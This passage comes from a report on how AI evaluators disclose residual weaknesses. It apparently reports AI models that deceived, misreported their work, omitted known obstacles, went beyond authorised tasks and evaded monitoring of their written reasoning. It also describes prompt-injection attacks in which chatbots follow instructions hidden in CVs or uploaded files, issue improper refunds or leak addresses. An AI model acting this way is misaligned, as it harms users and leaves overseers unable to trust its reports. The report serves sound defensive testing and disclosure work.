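Participants could act as the agency's manager and try out a chatbot for a few minutes. Half would get a sound chatbot, and half would get one that follows instructions hidden in CVs, a defect that sometimes shows during the trial. They would then either approve the chatbot or delay the launch to pay for a security test. They would earn money for good decisions and lose five times as much for approving a defective chatbot as for delaying a sound one.

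Half of each group also sees a certificate, with a link to a document stating that the certifier examined how the vendor manages AI and did not attack the chatbot. The researchers give the certificate to sound and defective chatbots equally often, so it doesn't indicate whether a chatbot has the defect. Half of the participants with a certificate, and half of those without, also read a warning, true of both chatbots, that chatbots of this type have followed hidden instructions and that nobody has tested this one for the problem.

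The table shows invented results, as the share of participants who approve the chatbot without a test.

| What participants see | Sound chatbot | Defective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither certificate nor warning | 60% | 10% |
| Certificate only | 75% | 35% |
| Warning only | 55% | 8% |
| Certificate and warning | 58% | 11% |

Without the certificate or the warning, 10 of every 70 chatbots that participants approve are defective, or about 14 per cent. If a defective launch is five times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the limit is about 17 per cent, so these participants are doing reasonably well. The certificate raises the defective share to 35 in 110, or about 32 per cent. For every 100 participants with a sound chatbot and 100 with a defective one, it prevents 15 unnecessary delays but leads to 25 more defective launches. If each delay counts as a loss of one unit, the certificate saves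 participants 15 units but loses them 125.

That would be evidence of false assurance, because the certificate changed decisions about a defect it had no bearing on. In this example, the warning almost removes the effect. If 30 per cent of participants had still approved the defective chatbot after reading both the certificate and the warning, telling buyers about the weakness would not be enough.

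The researchers could also measure the other outcomes by recording who opened the linked document and asking participants whether they had noticed the certificate, how much they trusted the chatbot and what they thought the certifier had checked. These questions have to come after the decision, because asking about the certificate's scope would prompt people to think about it. A participant who wrongly believes that the certifier tested the chatbot by attacking it needs clearer information, but one who knows that it didn't and approves the chatbot anyway may need a rule that requires such a test.

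The experiment would not have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 35 per cent, researchers would need about 40 people in each of the two groups, or about 200 in each for a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. It would be harder to recruit people who buy software for a living. Members of the public might be more easily impressed by a certificate than professionals are, or they might take more care because they have never had to get a purchase approved by a deadline.

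## How evaluators can report the weaknesses that remain

In the invented experiment, a short warning almost removed the certificate's effect on people's decisions. Evaluators who have attacked a product are well placed to write such warnings, because they know which attacks they tried, which succeeded and what they didn't test. A badge or a percentage leaves out most of this. Several existing reporting methods call for more of this detail, though their designers had different purposes.

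### What existing methods ask evaluators to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. The checklist covers tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The designers tried the scoring on several existing reports and expect to revise the checklist as the science of testing matures.

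Developers earn points for how well they describe a test, not for how the model performed, so a developer that fully described an alarming result could get full marks. That rewards candour, but the total can hide an important gap. A report that partly satisfies ten criteria scores five points, as does one that fully satisfies five and ignores the other five, which might include the detail a buyer needs most. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the checklist with three model reports published in spring 2025, before the checklist came out, partly to find changes that would noticeably help readers.

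Unlike the checklist, which covers what a model can do, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers what the safeguards stop. Its five principles form a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards. AISI expects safeguards to matter more as models become more capable, according to its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later added an example of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. A safety case helps critical readers by setting out the steps between a test result and a claim. For example, if the argument relies on banning suspicious accounts, readers can ask whether anyone tested the bans. But because a safety case argues that a system is safe, evaluators still need somewhere to list the system's weaknesses.

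The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, distinguish exploitable vulnerabilities from residual ones. A residual vulnerability is a flaw that attackers could use only with more skill, time or equipment than the evaluators expect them to have. A product can therefore pass with known flaws, on the assumption that attackers will lack these resources. That assumption is less reliable for jailbreaks, because once an expert has shared one, anyone can use it.

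A developer's tests may also not apply to products that other companies build on its model. CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, raised this problem with the US government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. It asked the institute to encourage developers to document how robust their guardrails are, and asked for guidance on how developers should tell those other companies about the uncertainty. Companies such as the recruitment agency's vendor would benefit.

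The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for independent auditors to examine leading AI developers using information that the public can't see. An audit report would state its scope, what the auditors left out and why, how much assurance they can give, and their conclusions, reservations and reasoning. It would also disclose any access the company had refused.

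Under the proposal, a buyer might still not see the details of an unrepaired flaw, because the public summary would only have to give the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. The details might appear only in the confidential version. A company could also fix problems before the auditors published. That is good for safety, but the auditors might then report no problems in a product that had failed a week earlier, and a buyer would want to know how they had tested the repair.

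| Method | Subject | What the evaluator discloses | What a buyer may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities | Details that help readers interpret the evidence | How well the safeguards resist attack |
| AISI's principles, with the example safety case | Safeguards against misuse | Evidence about the safeguards and the argument that rests on it | Whether products built on the model have the same safeguards |
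| Common Criteria | IT products | Flaws that only stronger attackers could use | Whether weaker attackers have since obtained the means |
| Audit report proposed by Brundage and colleagues | A leading AI developer | Scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning | Details of individual flaws |

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident auditors are in their conclusions. Higher levels require more time and access, and leave fewer ways for the auditors to be wrong. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

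| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal information | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; safety documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
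| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

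A buyer could easily mistake an audit's level for a grade of the company's safeguards. Auditors might have high assurance that the safeguards are very poor, and a company that advertised a "level 2 audit" would tell customers how closely the auditors looked but not what they found. The proposal's sample conclusions are much harder to misread. In the level 1 sample, auditors with three weeks and ordinary query access found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

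Even a correct finding can mislead someone who applies it too widely, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways it can happen. Auditors may examine a company's flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. And a company may protect its public service well but store the model so insecurely that a thief could run it without any safeguards. The researchers want audits of whole companies mainly for these reasons.

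Some of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from it, and not all 48 endorse every part. The proposal is also too expensive for most companies that sell chatbots. But a small vendor's testers could still state, at almost no cost, how long they had, what access they had and what they might have missed.

### How long a result stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. If one of these conditions changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until somebody reviewed it.

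A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so auditors may only need to review them thoroughly once or twice a year. They would also do a separate review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would continuously monitor the live product's settings and behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to void a result. If every edit to a chatbot's instructions counts, the certificate will lapse constantly and people will stop paying attention. If only a new model counts, a vendor could switch off a filter and keep the certificate.

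A result can also go out of date even if the product hasn't changed. AISI includes the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect what users get from a model. An expiry date is a crude remedy, but it at least prompts the buyer to check whether the result still holds.

### A residual-weakness statement

An evaluator could combine the best parts of these methods in a residual-weakness statement. In an invented example, an online furniture shop wants to buy a customer-service chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders and issues small refunds. The owner hires two testers, who spend 25 conversations trying to get a refund they aren't owed and 25 more trying to get a different customer's address.

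| Part of the statement | Entry for the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 3.2 on 1 March, with the model, instructions and filters that customers would get |
| Attackers' skill, time and budget | Two professional testers without inside knowledge; 40 hours and £6,000 in total |
| Successes and averages | Improper refunds in 9 of 25 conversations and addresses in 2 of 25; first success after 3 hours; 1,089 of 1,100 replies acceptable |
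| Untested areas | Languages other than English; the voice service; the smaller model that takes over at busy times; attackers with inside knowledge |
| Known flaws and their causes | A: The chatbot follows instructions in files that customers upload, because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data (7 refunds). B: The refund software does not check for itself that a manager has approved a refund (2 refunds). C: The chatbot reveals addresses, for reasons the testers could not establish (2 addresses) |
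| Repair status | A: Retested with variants. All 7 original attacks failed, but 12 of 40 variants worked. B: Claimed by the vendor, with no retest. C: None |
| Other protections | The refund software allows each account one refund of up to £50 a month. This limit held in 20 trials that assumed an attacker had already fooled the chatbot. Staff also review refunds daily, but the testers did not test the review |
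| Expiry | 30 May, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, instructions, filters or refund limit, if somebody publishes a new attack on the same model, or if a real attack succeeds |
| Conclusions a reader may not draw | That 99 per cent of attackers will fail; that the vendor has fixed flaw A; that the results apply to the untested areas; that the chatbot is safer or less safe than one that other testers attacked |

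The repair status is one of four values: none, claimed, retested with the original attack, or retested with variants. A repair can stop every copy of the original attack but hardly any of the variants, as the worked retest of the CV attack showed. The entry for flaw A therefore gives both results.

The list of forbidden conclusions is useful even if a careful reader could work it out from the other entries, because readers tend to turn a test result into a verdict even when the tester doesn't offer one. techUK (2024) reports that AISI does not intend its evaluations as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". An evaluator who states this limit on the same page as the results makes it harder for a salesperson to present them as such a stamp.

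### The same results as "99% safe"

The testers got what they wanted from this chatbot in 11 of 50 conversations, or 22 per cent, and in 36 per cent of the conversations about refunds. The vendor could still use the same test to advertise the chatbot as "99% safe", because 1,089 of its 1,100 replies were safe.

The rates are rough because the samples are small. If the conversations were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 20 to 55 per cent for refunds and from 2 to 25 per cent for addresses. The testers learned as they went, so the conversations weren't fully independent and the true uncertainty is harder to state. Even so, the owner would be unwise to plan on a failure rate of 1 per cent.

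She can also see from the statement that the more common failure is probably the less serious one. With the refund limit, someone with 20 accounts could take at most £1,000 a month, and the shop might accept that loss while the vendor works on a better filter. Nothing limits the harm from the address flaw, and a stalker needs only one address. She could therefore launch the chatbot with refunds switched on, but only after removing its access to addresses. She might also ask the vendor to keep the smaller model out of use until somebody has tested it.

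The claim "99% safe" would give her no reason to take either step and no way to know when to ask for a new test.

Even the full statement includes only what two people found in 40 hours and the untested areas they thought to list. A better attacker may succeed in an area they didn't list.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled after testing

Unfavourable results help only if someone acts on them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform.

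These tests measured the model's own conduct rather than its resistance to jailbreaks. They still concern safeguards, because a user who gives an agent access to files or accounts relies on it to stay within its instructions and to report honestly when it hasn't.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's decision involved weighing the new model's greater persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. The same persistence may help an agent finish more work and lead it to carry on without asking permission. A single average across all the tests could have shown an improvement despite this risk, which is a good reason to report important failures separately.

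OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch was probably costly. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision also followed months of scrutiny over incidents involving OpenAI's models, and without that scrutiny the same test results might not have stopped the release.

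Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but according to the Free Press Journal, the original news report did not identify the evaluations. Without their names, the scores and the threshold for release, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a competitor's model would have passed. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer can act on bad results, but the public account of it covers only a few parts of a residual-weakness statement.

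OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had used the intervening weeks to establish stronger safeguards. In passages that Zvi quotes from the new model's documentation, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations and was more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the results don't show how much it had improved on the cancelled model. A customer who heard only about the stronger safeguards might reasonably assume that the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were over.

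OpenAI put this weakness in the opening overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), where customers are most likely to see it. The overview also disclosed that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. That would belong under "other protections" in a residual-weakness statement, because the monitoring is one of the measures meant to catch a model that misbehaves. The system card also has a change log, so readers can see later amendments. Every residual-weakness statement about a product that changes often should have one.

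### Whether disclosure helps attackers

An attacker could learn from the furniture shop's statement that the chatbot can leak addresses and that nobody has tested it in French. GAO withheld its prompts to avoid helping attackers, and techUK reports that AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

Evaluators can reduce the danger by disclosing in stages:

1. They send the vendor the full attack straight away.
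2. They tell customers in confidence what an attacker could achieve, and which access to remove in the meantime.
3. They publish the results and the general cause once the vendor has retested a repair, or by a fixed deadline if it hasn't.
4. They keep working methods out of the public version for as long as those would enable serious harm.

The deadline matters because some flaws may never be completely fixed, and OpenAI itself expects prompt injection to be one of them. If evaluators waited for a complete fix before reporting a weakness, customers might never hear about it, even though they could have limited its effects by removing the chatbot's access to addresses.

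Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving the full report to the company's board, its senior executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary to the public. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor would confirm that it was fair, because the company could otherwise use security as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings.

Staged disclosure also requires people who are willing to report what they find. Developers' terms of service, written to deter misuse, can make independent researchers fear that they will lose their accounts or face legal action for testing a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect researchers from both penalties if they tested in good faith, followed published rules, disclosed flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. They add that the developer, the auditor or both should remain liable for harm.

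Even without a law, developers can publish permission to test, provide an address for reports and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for ordinary security flaws. The chatbot vendor could do this within a week, and a researcher might then report the next flaw before a thief uses it.

### Whether candour penalises honest firms

When OpenAI disclosed why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the headlines were about deception, including Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* and one in the Free Press Journal. A competitor that had never tested for deception would have had nothing to disclose and no bad publicity. The chatbot vendor could face the same disadvantage if its statement lists three flaws and a rival's website lists none.

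Requiring every vendor to complete the same statement would remove much of this disadvantage, because buyers would compare one set of flaws with another and notice any blank entry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and buyers could treat an unexplained blank in the same way. Governments could first require the statement in their own purchasing. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits in public procurement, with especially strong requirements for sectors such as health and defence.

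The proposal also supports AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier AI. Evaluators following it would tell readers who they were, what the evaluation covered, how far their access was limited and what restrictions applied to publication. Restrictions on publication matter because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish may have found flaws that readers never hear about.

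But common forms would not be enough if companies put different amounts of effort into testing. Suppose one vendor pays for 40 hours of testing and discloses 11 successful attacks, and another pays for four hours and discloses one. The second vendor looks better, even though its testers might have had just as many successes in 40 hours. Even if both vendors report their hours, a busy buyer may look only at the number of successes. A better rule would set the testers' goals and a minimum amount of testing for each type of product, such as 40 hours for any chatbot that can issue refunds.

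Such a rule is meant to stop a vendor from gaining sales by not looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. A vendor with weak safeguards would still lose sales, as it should.

### Whether anyone reads the caveats

The shop's statement takes up most of a page. If practitioners are right that corporate buyers check only a few controls in a SOC 2 report, many won't read nine entries about a chatbot. Evaluators should therefore put a short summary beside the headline score, in type of the same size:

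> 99 per cent of replies were acceptable, but two testers with 40 hours between them got improper refunds in 9 of 25 conversations and another customer's address in 2 of 25. Nobody has fixed the address flaw. The tests covered only English text, and the results expire on 30 May or when the product changes.

A buyer can read this in about 20 seconds. It leaves out the causes and the other protections, which she can look up. The evaluator should write it, or at least approve it, because a vendor choosing the facts would be tempted to mention only the refund limit.

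Some developers already place short overviews in front of long technical documents, but people still quote individual scores without their context. OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests the model did not refuse therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a large improvement. But a buyer can't learn from the percentage alone how skilled the attackers were or how many attempts they made. The percentage may also make the product look weaker than it is, because OpenAI uses separate filters and later monitoring to catch some of what the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI could cover both points in two more sentences beside the figure.

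A longer statement could cause false assurance. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiment, a longer label made a system seem more competent. Buyers might similarly be impressed that a vendor had completed all nine entries and overlook their content. Researchers could test this by adding the summary and the full statement to the proposed experiment on certificates and counting how many participants still approved the defective chatbot after seeing each.
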